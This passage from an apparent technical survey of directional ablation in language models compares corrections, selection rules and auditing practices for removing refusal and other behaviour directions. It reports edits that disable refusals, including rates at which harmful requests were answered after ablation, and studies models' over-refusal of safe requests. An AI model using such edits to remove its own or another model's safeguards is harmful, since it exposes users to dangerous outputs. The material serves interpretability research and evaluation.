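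They compared the three edits on 100 everyday instructions, counting an answer as rewritten if its text was less than 50% similar to the unedited model's answer. These are the percentages rewritten, averaged over six samples of contrast prompts:

| Model | Overlap | Plain ablation | Affine correction | Ablating c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.02 | 59 | 61 | 60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.03 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
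| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.04 | 35 | 41 | 34 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.13 | 68 | 55 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.32 | 88 | 70 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 46 | 73 | 34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.44 | 44 | 72 | 26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.47 | 73 | 72 | 33 |

Removing the shared component from the direction preserved 12 to 40 more answers per hundred in the four models with overlaps above 0.3, and changed the number by at most 5 in the other four. The overlap predicted the benefit well, with a rank correlation of 0.98, though across only eight models. Computing the overlap requires no generated text, so a researcher can check in advance whether the correction is likely to matter.

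The affine correction did surprisingly badly in the two Llama models, where it rewrote about 27 more answers per hundred than plain ablation. Dang and Ngo point to variation in the size of the shared part, as in the 130-unit example. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two corrections performed alike in Gemma 2 2B, which has almost the same overlap as Llama 3.1 8B. A reference mean taken from the end of the prompt may also suit the tokens of a reply better in some models than in others.

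The one clear loss of answer quality mentioned earlier came from the affine correction in Gemma 2 9B. With the correction, the model's answers lost 28% of comparisons with the unedited model's and won 4.5%. These results don't cover the affine correction at a middle layer, where Marshall and colleagues use it.

### Emotion directions

Dang and Ngo repeated the analysis in all eight models with directions for happiness, sadness, anger and fear, each computed from short stories. Within every model, ranking the four emotions by overlap gave the same order as ranking them by how much rewriting of unrelated answers the correction prevented. Four items fall into a given order by chance one time in 24, so a match in all eight models is good evidence that the shared part also causes damage with directions other than refusal.

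Ablation at ordinary strength hardly changed the emotions themselves. The share of stories that a judge model assigned to the target emotion moved by an average of 2.9 percentage points. At three times that strength, ablating c removed 60% of the emotion's typical words but lowered that share by only 19 points. It also rewrote 53% to 62% of unrelated answers. The anger direction mostly affected closing quotation marks, because the angry characters shouted. Ablating this direction moved their anger from the dialogue into the narration.

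Correcting the direction can protect ordinary text without making the edit effective. An emotion is expressed throughout a story, whereas Dang and Ngo argue that removing one direction at the last layer suits behaviours that depend on a few tokens.

### Mistaken refusals

A direction that overlaps with another behaviour needs a different correction. Chat models sometimes refuse safe requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about killing a Python process. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove these mistaken refusals while keeping the proper ones.

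They used 128 harmful requests, 128 safe requests that sound harmful, and 128 ordinary harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless mean from the mean for harmful requests gave a proper-refusal vector v. Subtracting the same harmless mean from the mean for safe requests that sound harmful gave a mistaken-refusal vector w. Of the harmful and harmful-sounding prompts, they kept only those the model leaned towards refusing.

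The two vectors use the same harmless prompts, which by itself can produce a cosine of about 0.5, and the safe requests were also designed to resemble harmful ones. Ablating w in Llama 2 7B made the model answer 100% of the safe test requests, up from 15%, but also 46% of the harmful requests, up from 2%.

Wang and colleagues therefore subtract the part of w that lies along v. With v scaled to length one, the corrected vector is

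w' = w − λv(v·w)

When λ is 1, w' is perpendicular to v, so ablating it leaves an activation's component along v unchanged.

These are the percentages of requests answered before and after ablating w' with λ at 1. OR-Bench supplied the safe prompts used to extract w, and the XSTest set contains 66 safe requests that Llama 2 7B was especially likely to refuse:

| Model | Harmful requests | Safe requests, OR-Bench | Safe requests, XSTest |
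|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 3.2 → 2.3 | 60.9 → 74.2 | 56.1 → 57.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.1 → 6.1 | 27.3 → 47.6 | 86.4 → 93.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.6 → 5.4 | 14.8 → 65.6 | 13.6 → 42.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.6 → 2.3 | 5.5 → 26.7 | 24.3 → 34.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.3 → 0.8 | 4.7 → 30.5 | 40.9 → 51.5 |

The edit was much more specific than ablating w directly. Harmful answers rose most in Llama 2 7B, by about five of the 128 test requests. The gains on safe requests were largest on OR-Bench, where the extraction prompts came from. On a third set, OKTest, results ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 6, so the direction partly reflects the kind of request in OR-Bench. The XSTest gain in Llama 2 7B is uncertain because another table in the paper gives 57.6% after the edit instead of 42.4%.

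MMLU scores fell by 0.2 to 0.8 points and ARC scores by 0.1 to 1.1. The correction isn't the only reason these drops were small, because Wang and colleagues had already discarded candidate vectors that raised KL divergence on the first token above 0.2. They attribute the stable MMLU scores to this filter.

### The price of keeping proper refusals

Making w' fully perpendicular to v also preserves refusals that most people would call mistaken. Llama 2 7B edited this way still refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish before cooking them. With λ at 0.8 it answered but warned that this could harm the fish, and with λ at 0.6 it gave ordinary instructions.

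Lowering λ also weakens the protection. These are results for the same model, in percent:

| Setting | Safe OR-Bench requests answered | Harmful requests answered, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 14.8 | 3 |
| λ = 1 | 65.6 | 5 |
| λ = 0.8 | 89.8 | 9 |
| λ = 0.6 | 96.1 | 24 |

The right value of λ depends on how many proper refusals one is willing to lose. A report that gives only the formula omits this value, which can determine whether the edit is fairly specific or removes many proper refusals.

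The correction can also change which layer yields the most effective vector. In Llama 3 8B, the most effective proper-refusal vectors came from around layer 13, but with λ at 0.6, the most effective corrected vectors came mostly from layer 24. Wang and colleagues correct each vector against the proper-refusal vector from the same layer and token position, but they ablate the result at every layer. Even with λ at 1, a corrected vector from layer 24 is not necessarily perpendicular to the proper-refusal vector at layer 13.

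### The ridge correction

An overlap with skills is harder to define, because a model has too many skills to list. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, reduce it indirectly. They wanted Qwen models to stop refusing questions about Chinese politics while still refusing harmful requests, and computed their direction as

(S₀ + λI)⁻¹d

where d is the difference of means between refused and answered prompts, S₀ is the covariance of activations on the answered prompts, and I is the identity matrix. They then rescale the result to length one. Here λ is the ridge penalty, unrelated to the λ in the previous correction. The formula resembles the penalised probe discussed earlier, except that the covariance comes from only one of the two sets.

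The idea is that an activation varies a lot along directions the model uses for ordinary tasks, so the edit should rely less on those directions. Suppose one entry of an activation varies with mathematical content and has a variance of 9 on answered prompts, while another, independent entry has a variance of 1. The difference of means is (2, 2), or (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length one. With a negligible penalty, the formula gives (0.11, 0.99), which almost leaves out the mathematical entry. With a penalty of 10, it gives (0.50, 0.87).

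This makes sense for steering, which adds the vector and would now barely change the mathematical entry. García-Ferrero and colleagues also tried removing the component along the vector before adding the new amount, but their automatic search for the best settings selected plain addition every time. Ablating (0.11, 0.99) would leave 62% of the mean gap, for the same reason that ablating a probe direction leaves some of it.

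Their penalty of 0.01 also unexpectedly amplifies parts of the difference of means when there are few prompts. Their smaller dataset has 562 answered prompts, whose activations can vary in at most 561 directions. The estimated variance is zero in every other direction, so the formula multiplies the difference of means by 100 there, even if ordinary text varies a lot in that direction.

### Does the ridge correction protect skills?

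García-Ferrero and colleagues tested it on an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, with two sets of prompts and two ways of averaging them. The weighted version gives more weight to prompts with clearer refusals or answers, and measures activations from the average of borderline cases. The table shows percentages without and with the ridge correction. The unedited model refused 92% of the political questions and 99% of the harmful requests, and scored 76.9 on engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU:

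| Prompts and averaging | Political questions refused | Harmful requests refused | Engineering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| About China, plain | 33 → 27 | 81 → 82 | 72.6 → 71.5 |
| About China, weighted | 55 → 47 | 91 → 90 | 74.9 → 73.4 |
| Extended, plain | 59 → 67 | 92 → 87 | 74.7 → 70.8 |
| Extended, weighted | 34 → 24 | 84 → 99 | 71.4 → 67.7 |

The paper recommends the last combination, which removed most political refusals without any measured loss of refusals to harmful requests. But it had the lowest engineering score of the eight edits, 9 points below the unedited model, and the ridge correction lowered engineering scores in all four comparisons.

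The comparisons don't isolate the correction's effect, because the automatic search chose the steering strength and number of layers separately for each vector. Those settings matched only for the weighted vectors from prompts about China. For those vectors, the correction reduced political refusals by 8 points and the engineering score by 1.6.

The extended set included 1,000 mathematics and arithmetic prompts among those the model answered, but correcting with it still lowered the GSM8K score for the plain vector from 94.9 to 90.9. For the weighted vector, the score rose from 94.3 to 96.1. The study therefore shows that the correction can improve control over refusals, but not that it reliably protects skills.

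The recommended version was less specific in two 4-billion-parameter models. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 99% to 55% in one and from 98% to 78% in the other, while scores on the skill benchmarks stayed close to normal. García-Ferrero and colleagues suspect that smaller models represent different kinds of refusal in similar ways, which would make them harder for the correction to separate.

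### Subtracting skill vectors

A second method also goes by the name of ridge correction. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, credits it to García-Ferrero and colleagues, but the calculation is different. Frank first lists the things to protect, namely mathematics, coding, reasoning, writing and safety. For each of them, eight prompts supply an average activation and the main direction in which activations vary. These ten vectors form the columns of a matrix A, and the corrected direction is

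r' = r − A(AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀr

The subtracted term is the mixture of skill vectors that best matches r, with a penalty on large weights. For example, if there were only one skill vector, of length one, and its overlap with r were 0.07, a penalty of 0.01 would reduce the overlap to 0.0007, while a penalty of 1 would reduce it only to 0.035. Frank then subtracts any remaining overlap and rescales the result.

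Frank reports that this lowers the overall overlap with the protected vectors from about 7% to about 0%. In a 7B DeepSeek model, plain and corrected ablation produced identical refusal rates at every layer tested, so the correction didn't weaken the edit. But Frank doesn't test whether the correction preserved the skills. If the overlap was only about 7% before the correction, there may have been little damage to prevent.

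Some of that 7% may not have involved skills. An average over eight mathematics prompts contains a component shared with all text as well as anything specific to mathematics, so subtracting the average also removes some of that shared component from the direction.

Frank's results for Qwen3 8B show the limits of protecting a fixed list of skills, which in this case didn't include factual knowledge. Ablation was meant to stop the model from censoring its answers about Chinese politics, but afterward 39% of 96 replies described the wrong event and 20% gave wrong dates. Some replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. Frank also made the edit much stronger than ordinary ablation by subtracting 2 to 20 times the component along the direction. But strength alone doesn't explain the errors, because ablating a safety direction in the same model produced no wrong events in 48 replies.

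### Perpendicular directions can still interact

Most of these corrections aim to make the direction perpendicular to a signal that the edit should preserve. Wollschläger and colleagues' experiments showed that this protects the signal only where the edit is made.

Suppose an activation has 6 units along w' and 2 along a perpendicular, protected direction v. The next layer adds half of the w' component to the v component, which normally rises to 5. Ablating w' doesn't change the 2 units along v, but it leaves the next layer with nothing to add, so the v component stays at 2, 60% lower than it would have been.

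Frank suggests a real example in Qwen3 8B, where ablating the safety direction reportedly removed political censorship even though the safety and political directions had a cosine of only about 0.05. The evidence is weak, because 35% of the 48 coded replies after that edit were still refusals, and Frank presents the interaction as a hypothesis. The protected behaviour therefore needs its own test, even when the cosine is zero.

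### What each correction adds to the settings

| Correction | Additional details to report |
|---|---|
| Affine | Prompts, token position and layer used for the reference mean |
| Removing the shared part | Whether the mean covers harmless prompts only |
| Removing overlap with another behaviour | The second contrast, and λ |
| Ridge with a covariance | Prompts used for the covariance, and the penalty |
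| Subtracting skill vectors | The skills, how each vector was computed, and the penalty |

The details of how unwanted components are removed can matter as much as the original extraction settings. When Dang and Ngo used the mean of both prompt sets instead of the harmless mean, the correction also removed the useful signal.

A correction can also protect the wrong thing if it uses a poorly estimated vector. In Yi 1.5 9B, Frank first found a cosine of 0.83 between the political and safety directions using eight pairs of safety prompts, but it fell to 0.06 with 120 pairs. In GLM-4 9B, broadening the political prompts lowered the cosine at layer 6 from 0.93 to 0.16. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons.

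A researcher who makes several corrections also has to report their order. For example, suppose r is (0.5, 0.5, 0.71), the shared direction is (1, 0, 0) and a second behaviour lies along (0.6, 0.8, 0). Removing the shared direction from r reduces their overlap to zero, but then removing the second behaviour changes it to −0.31, because the two removed directions aren't perpendicular. Projecting out both at once leaves (0, 0, 1), which overlaps with neither.

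## Picking one direction from many candidates

After choosing the prompts, the method and any corrections, a researcher has one candidate direction for every token position and layer. Llama 3 8B has 160 candidates, and using three sets of contrast prompts and two extraction methods would raise that to 960. Directional ablation removes only one of them, so the researcher needs a rule for picking it, and different rules can pick directions with different side effects.

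### The 2024 selection rule

Arditi and colleagues score each candidate on 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts, none of which they used to compute the directions. They pick the candidate whose ablation gives the lowest average log-odds of a refusal token on the harmful prompts, as long as it passes three filters:

| Filter | What it excludes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the direction must bring the average refusal log-odds on harmless prompts above 0 | Directions whose removal disrupts refusal but which can't cause it | Whether the direction represents refusal or something that leads to it, such as harm |
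| Ablation must cause an average KL divergence below 0.1 on harmless prompts | Directions whose removal changes how ordinary replies start | Changes later in the reply, or on prompts unlike these 32 |
| The layer must be in the first 80% of the model | Late directions that may only block the words of a refusal | Earlier directions that do the same |

Under this rule, an edit is specific enough if it barely changes the first token of replies to generic requests, and the rule ranks edits that meet this standard only by refusal score. A candidate with a KL divergence of 0.099 therefore beats one with 0.001 if its refusal score is lower, even when the difference in scores is too small to matter. For example, log-odds of −5 and −9 correspond to refusal-token probabilities of 0.7% and 0.01%. The model would almost never start with a refusal token in either case, but the rule selects the second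 candidate even if it does much more damage, as long as its KL divergence stays within the limit.

The validation prompts also leave out some of the most informative cases. Arditi and colleagues discard harmful prompts that the unedited model leans towards answering and harmless prompts that it leans towards refusing. Zhao and colleagues used exceptions like these to distinguish harm from refusal. Without such prompts, a direction for harm and a direction for refusal could both pass every filter.

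To check that the edit hadn't merely blocked certain words, Arditi and colleagues asked the edited Llama 3 8B to repeat a stock refusal sentence. The model repeated it, which is reassuring, but this is a single example from one model.

### How close the winners came to the limits

These are the published scores of the selected directions:

| Model | Refusal log-odds after ablation | Refusal log-odds after addition | KL divergence |
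|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | −4.4 | 1.641 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 7B | −5.4 | 1.107 | 0.069 |
| Qwen 14B | −5.1 | 1.606 | 0.014 |
| Qwen 72B | −4.2 | 1.885 | 0.034 |
| Yi 6B | −6.7 | 1.968 | 0.046 |
| Yi 34B | −11.1 | 1.865 | 0.069 |
| Gemma 2B | −14.4 | 6.709 | 0.067 |
| Gemma 7B | −12.2 | 6.851 | 0.091 |
| Llama 2 7B | −5.3 | 5.941 | 0.073 |
| Llama 2 13B | −4.4 | 2.794 | 0.092 |
| Llama 2 70B | −4.6 | 5.191 | 0.036 |
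| Llama 3 8B | −9.7 | 7.681 | 0.064 |
| Llama 3 70B | −7.8 | 0.126 | 0.021 |

Arditi and colleagues don't explain why they set the KL limit at 0.1. A limit of 0.09 would have disqualified the directions for Gemma 7B and Llama 2 13B, and a limit of 0.05 would have disqualified eight of the 13. Readers can't tell which directions would have replaced them, because the paper plots all candidates' refusal scores only for Llama 3 8B and doesn't give their KL divergences. The replacement could be a nearly identical direction from the next layer or a very different one.

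A stricter limit wouldn't necessarily have prevented more damage. A limit of 0.07 would have excluded the direction for Llama 2 13B, which lowered the model's GSM8K score by only 0.3 points, but kept the one for Qwen 7B, which lowered that model's score by 6.3 points.

The direction selected for Llama 3 70B only just passed the induction filter. Its average log-odds of 0.126 correspond to a refusal-token probability of 53%, compared with 75% for the next lowest, Qwen 7B. With only 32 prompts, this margin could easily be due to chance. If the log-odds had a standard deviation of 3 across prompts, the standard error of the average would be 0.53, and a candidate with a true average of 0.126 would fail the filter about four times in ten.

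### Small changes to the rule

Researchers still use the 2024 rule, but not always with the same score. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) keeps all three limits, but compares the probability of the refusal tokens with that of a list of compliant tokens instead of all other tokens. Suppose adding a direction gives the refusal tokens a total probability of 0.3, the compliant tokens 0.2 and the remaining tokens 0.5. The 2024 score is log(0.3/0.7), or −0.85, so the candidate fails the induction filter. The newer score is log(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, so it passes.

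Ambiguity in a published method can have a similar effect. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) re-examines a method for finding the attention heads (parts of the attention step) responsible for social bias. Two interpretations of the method's reference point each gave a set of ten heads, and only two heads appeared in both sets.

A researcher can measure this sensitivity by varying the thresholds. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) tested 432 combinations of the six thresholds in its own steering method. Changing any one of five thresholds moved the average gain by no more than 0.2 percentage points from its usual 20.8, but changing the sixth moved it by 6.3 points. A similar sweep for an ablation direction should also record the damage at each setting.

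### COSMIC

A rule based on refusal tokens fails if a model refuses in unusual words. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, propose a method that compares activations instead. It starts with difference-of-means candidates from the last five template tokens at every layer, then scores them as follows:

1. Find the 10% of layers where the average harmful and harmless activations have the lowest cosine similarity.
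2. Add the candidate direction while the model runs on harmless prompts, and ablate it while the model runs on harmful ones.
3. Average the resulting activations at the start of the reply in the chosen layers.
4. Compute cos(harmless with addition, harmful) + cos(harmful with ablation, harmless).

The method selects the candidate with the highest sum. A sum of 2 would mean that adding the candidate made harmless activations point in exactly the same direction as harmful ones, and that ablating it made harmful activations point in exactly the same direction as harmless ones.

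Siu and colleagues describe their method as independent of the model's outputs, but it keeps the 0.1 limit on KL divergence, which depends on output probabilities. It also keeps the 80% limit on layers and adds a filter for the last template token. In Llama 3.1 70B, the scores for the other four tokens peaked between layers 25 and 35, while the last token's score rose sharply in later layers. Siu and colleagues suspect that directions taken from later layers at this token directly alter the activations being compared without stopping the refusal, so they discard last-token candidates from layers beyond the median peak of the other tokens.

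They tested COSMIC on eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. These are its choices for ordinary directional ablation, with tokens counted back from the end of the template:

| Model | 2024 rule | COSMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Token 5, layer 25 | Token 5, layer 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Token 5, layer 11 | Token 5, layer 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | Token 5, layer 12 | Token 1, layer 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Token 3, layer 50 | Token 3, layer 49 |
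| Qwen 2.5 7B | Token 1, layer 15 | Token 1, layer 15 |
| Gemma 2 27B | None | Token 4, layer 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Token 1, layer 23 | Token 2, layer 23 |
| Gemma 7B | Token 1, layer 14 | Token 4, layer 14 |

Where both rules returned a direction, the layers they chose were at most one apart, although the tokens differed in three of the seven models. Siu and colleagues report that COSMIC generally reduced refusals about as well as the 2024 rule but was occasionally worse.

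The direction chosen for Gemma 2 27B shows a weakness in the score, because ablating it had essentially no effect on refusals. It was taken at the input to layer 0, where an activation contains only the token's starting vector. At a template token, that vector is the same for every prompt, so the difference of means should be zero and removing it should do nothing. But harmful and harmless activations are unusually similar in this model, so even an edit that does nothing can get a high similarity score, and its KL divergence of zero passes the filter. The 2024 rule returned no direction for this model, which was a more useful result.

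COSMIC's main advantage appeared when Siu and colleagues added a system prompt that made the models refuse everything, so refusal tokens couldn't be used to distinguish harmful validation prompts from harmless ones. With this system prompt on the validation prompts only, COSMIC chose the same token and layer as before in 10 of 12 cases (six models, two kinds of edit). In one exception, ordinary ablation on Qwen 2.5 72B, the choice moved from layer 49 to layer 58, but success on the test prompts changed by only one percentage point. Two directions from layers far apart can therefore have almost the same success rate, which leaves side effects as the main reason to prefer one.

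Even neighbouring candidates may have different side effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two rules chose the same token and adjacent layers, but TruthfulQA scores fell by 8.0 points with the 2024 rule's direction and 3.2 with COSMIC's. In Gemma 2 9B, they chose the same layer and adjacent tokens, and the scores fell by 5.7 and 1.3 points, respectively.

The choice of direction may not explain all of these gaps. Both rules gave the same token and layer in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but the changes in TruthfulQA still differed by more than two points in Llama and more than one point in Qwen. Siu and colleagues also caution that the edits differ in how strongly they affect refusal, so a smaller fall in TruthfulQA could reflect a weaker edit.

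### Three reasonable rules, three winners

*Angular Steering* (2025) uses a simpler rule. It picks the candidate with the highest average cosine similarity to the others, on the grounds that similar candidates are stable estimates of the same feature. But if the contrasting prompts also differ in topic, the candidates may be similar because they all include that topic difference. The rule also doesn't measure how well each candidate's edit works or how much damage it does.

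Suppose a researcher wants to stop a model from adding unnecessary warnings to its answers. The researcher tests four invented candidates on 32 prompts that normally produce such warnings, and measures KL divergence on unrelated prompts:

| Candidate | Replies that still contain a warning | KL divergence | Average cosine with other candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 32 | 0.095 | 0.62 |
| B | 3 of 32 | 0.020 | 0.55 |
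| C | 2 of 32 | 0.060 | 0.81 |
| D | 0 of 32 | 0.140 | 0.70 |

Each of these rules is defensible:

| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Fewest warnings, with KL divergence below 0.1 | A |
| Lowest KL divergence, with no more than three warnings | B |
| Highest average cosine with the other candidates | C |

The threshold matters as much as the rule. The first rule would select D with a KL limit of 0.15, C with 0.09, and B with 0.05. These choices depend on small differences in success, since each candidate differs from the next by only one reply. KL divergence varies much more in proportion, and B's is about a fifth of A's. Unless one remaining warning is much better than three, B is probably the most specific choice, but the first rule would select it only with a strict limit.

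Averages can also hide differences between prompts. *Where to Steer* (2026) constructs an example with two layers and four inputs, where steering works best at one layer for two of the inputs and at the other layer for the remaining two. Steering an input at the wrong layer pushes the model away from the target behaviour. A single direction chosen by its average score could likewise work well on some prompts and badly on others.

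### Why the winner looks better than it is

The candidate with the best score is usually ahead partly by luck. Suppose 20 candidates each remove unnecessary warnings from 80% of replies, and a researcher tests each on a separate random sample of 32 prompts. On average, the best score will be about 92%, but the winner will still succeed on only 80% of new prompts. This gap, called selection bias, is usually smaller in practice because researchers test all the candidates on the same prompts and many candidates are similar.

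Damage estimates have the same problem, because a candidate near the KL limit is more likely to pass if the validation prompts happen to understate its damage. The KL divergences that Arditi and colleagues published come from the same 32 harmless prompts they used for selection, so they are probably a little too low, especially for directions close to the 0.1 limit. The refusal results don't have this bias because they come from separate test prompts.

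*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) measured the combined effect of fitting and selection for directions that reduce bias in judge models. When the direction, layer and strength came from data separate from the test data, the improvement was 13% to 18% smaller than when everything came from the same data.

Selecting on test data can also reverse a conclusion. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) examined models of brain recordings, in which researchers often look for the layer that predicts best. Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer that had seemed better than the final output turned out to be worse.

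Selection matters less when the leading candidates have nearly the same score. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), a study of probes on language models, the top three layers differed by less than 0.015 on the study's correlation measure. But candidates with nearly the same selection score can still cause different amounts of damage, as the TruthfulQA results for Llama 3.1 8B suggest.

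Comparing a selection rule with random choice shows how much the rule contributes. *TopoSteer* (2026) includes this control when comparing rules for choosing where to steer. In one set of results with a single steered layer, random choice scored only 2 to 6 points below the best rule on each of six traits, and beat the paper's own rule on one. For ablation, comparing the top-ranked candidate with a random one that also passes the filters would show whether the final ranking improves specificity or only success.

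To avoid selection bias, a researcher needs separate prompts for computing the candidate directions, choosing between them and reporting the result. This applies both to the harmless prompts used to measure damage and to the prompts that produce the target behaviour. If the researcher sees the test results, changes the KL limit and selects again, the test prompts have become validation prompts, and the researcher needs a fresh test set to report the new result.

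## Auditing an ablation claim

A report that researchers "removed X by ablating the X direction" can contain three separate claims, and readers easily take evidence for one as evidence for the others.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The edit works | On new prompts, X becomes much rarer than in the unedited model, and the replies stay coherent |
| The edit is specific | Other behaviour changes little, including behaviour closely related to X |
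| The direction represents X | Activations along it follow X even without the topics or wording that usually accompany X, and editing it changes the model's judgements about X as well as its replies |

Some papers also call an effect "specific" when other directions of similar size don't produce it. An edit can meet this standard and still do a lot of unintended harm to the model's other behavior. For example, ablating a direction like Buchan's agreement direction might reduce sycophancy more than ablating any random direction, yet also make the model reject well-established facts.

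Passing that test doesn't establish what the direction represents either. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering vectors at 109 settings with three kinds of control vector. The steering vectors clearly changed the intended behaviour and the controls hardly affected it, but the paper cautions that this doesn't make the direction a unique representation of the behaviour.

### Rebuilding the direction

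An audit starts by recomputing the direction from the published extraction settings and comparing it with the stored vector, if there is one. The comparison should use the absolute value of the cosine similarity, because ablating −r is the same edit as ablating r (the two minus signs in r(r·x) cancel).

The auditor then needs to know how much the direction and the edit's results vary when no setting changes. To find out, the auditor draws several new samples of prompts from the same source, and rebuilds the direction and reruns the edit for each one. This gives a normal range for the cosine, the success rate and the damage. After that, the auditor changes one setting at a time and looks for results outside that range.

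These invented results are for an edit meant to stop a model from adding unnecessary warnings:

| Change | Cosine with the original | Replies with a warning | KL divergence on unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 12% | 0.03 |
| New prompts from the same source, ten draws | 0.94 to 0.97 | 10% to 15% | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| Next layer | 0.95 | 13% | 0.03 |
| Last token of the request | 0.45 | 14% | 0.09 |
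| Contrast prompts matched for topic | 0.70 | 35% | 0.01 |

Extracting the direction from the next layer makes no detectable difference. Extracting it at the end of the request gives a very different direction that works equally well but does three times as much damage. Testing only whether the edit works would miss this damage, since many directions can control the same behaviour. Matching the topics makes the edit less effective and less damaging, but that alone doesn't show which direction is closer to caution.

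The angle and the outcomes both matter, because neither predicts the other well. Chance is a poor standard for judging an angle. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that in a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of 0.012, and only 5% of pairs exceed 0.031. A cosine of 0.45 is far above that, but by the ablation formula, removing one direction would still leave 80% of an activation along the other.

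Changing the prompts can also change which layer the selection rule picks. Auditors should therefore first test new prompts with the layer and token position fixed, to isolate the effect of the prompts. They should then rerun the selection rule to see how much the result of the whole procedure changes.

With six settings and three alternatives for each, changing one setting at a time takes 18 rebuilds, while testing every combination would take 4,096. Changing one at a time misses interactions, so settings that are likely to affect each other, such as layer and token position, also need testing together.

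### A short disclosure list

An outsider can do this only if the report gives enough detail. Each item below can expose a particular error:

| What to disclose | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Contrast prompts, and how the researchers sorted them | The direction includes topic, length or format |
| Chat template, system prompt, reasoning mode and token position | The rebuilt direction comes from a different point in the text |
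| Layer and exact tensor read, and every place edited | The researchers measured one quantity and edited another |
| Method, penalties, and corrections in order | The edit leaves most of the mean gap in place, or removes something it should protect |
| Number of candidates, selection rule and data splits | The winner looks good partly by luck |
| Strength of the edit | The edit reverses the component instead of removing it |
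| Unedited model's results on the same test prompts | There was little or no behaviour to remove |
| Scoring method, controls and spread over repeats | The judge, general disruption or chance explains the result |

The "exact tensor" is easy to overlook. Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe* that in Mamba, a recurrent architecture, each block returns its output separately from the residual stream it should be added to. Software that saves only the returned stream is one block behind, and because it runs without raising an error, the mistake can go unnoticed. The saved vector differed from the correct one by 31% of its length in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end.

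### Random directions

Random directions are the standard baseline. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which steers models towards or away from declining to answer, found no clear systematic change with random directions. But that control used a single generation run, so it doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

A single random direction isn't enough as a control, because it can have effects of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering along one random direction lowered the study's measure of social events in stories by 6.6 percentage points, and by 7.8 at a higher strength. The intended direction still had a much larger effect, but in a study with a weaker result, researchers could easily have misread the random direction's effect.

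The number of controls also limits how strong the evidence can be. With 20 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.05, even if the direction beats all of them. With 200 controls, it is 1/201, or about 0.005. *How Far Can You Steer?* uses only 20 directions per comparison, so it treats the results as descriptive.

The size of the change an ablation makes depends on how much of the activation lies along the ablated direction, so the researcher doesn't set it. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts for on average only 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so ablating it removes almost nothing. Ablating a direction computed from real activations usually removes far more. If it also has a larger effect than ablating a random direction, that may be only because the edit is bigger.

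### Matching the size of the edit

Jiang deals with this by choosing random directions along which activations vary about as much as they do along the tested direction. Edits matched only on variance can differ in size, because ablation also removes the average component, which doesn't contribute to the variance. If activations along the tested direction have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, ablation removes a mean squared component of 104. Along a control direction with the same standard deviation and a mean of zero, it removes only 4. Matching the mean squared component is therefore safer for ablation.

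Another option is to match the damage. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, tested a steering vector against sycophancy in Qwen3 14B, along with 960 control vectors. They scaled every vector until it caused a KL divergence of about 0.1 on unrelated prompts. The original vector had an effect of 4.23 on their scale:

| Control | 95th percentile of effects | Controls that beat the original | Controls with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
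|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random mixture of the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 8% |
| Difference of means with the sign of each pair flipped at random | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25% |

The original vector had a larger effect than every random direction. But random directions still averaged 26% of its effect, and vectors with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the original averaged 73%. A larger effect than random directions therefore doesn't show that a researcher has found the right direction, because many imperfect versions of it would also have a larger effect.

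Flipping the signs of the pair differences was meant to remove the link with the behaviour while keeping everything else about the extraction. This shortens the average difference, as expected, but rescaling restores its length, and the rescaled vector can still lie close to the original. Luo and colleagues show that adding more pairs doesn't necessarily fix this. Whether it does depends on how much of each pair's difference lies along the average difference.

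The problem should be worse for ablation, where a cosine of −0.9 is as close a match as 0.9. The flipped vectors pointed towards and away from the original about equally often, so roughly half would have had an absolute cosine of at least 0.5. Reports that use shuffled labels should give the cosines between the resulting vectors and the original. A near-zero average effect in steering isn't reassuring by itself, because the effects of vectors pointing in opposite directions cancel out.

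### Directions for unrelated concepts

A direction that represents something in the model may disrupt it more than a random direction would, even if it is unrelated to the target. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested this with vectors that make a model perform a given word task. It compared each target vector with vectors of equal length for other tasks.

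In Llama, the target vector had an effect of 0.82, and the comparison vectors ranged from −0.32 to 0.09. In Qwen, the target vector had an effect of 0.54, but three vectors for other tasks had effects between 0.61 and 0.67. A random vector in Qwen had an effect of 0.18, so a researcher who used it as the only control would have wrongly concluded that the effect was specific to the target.

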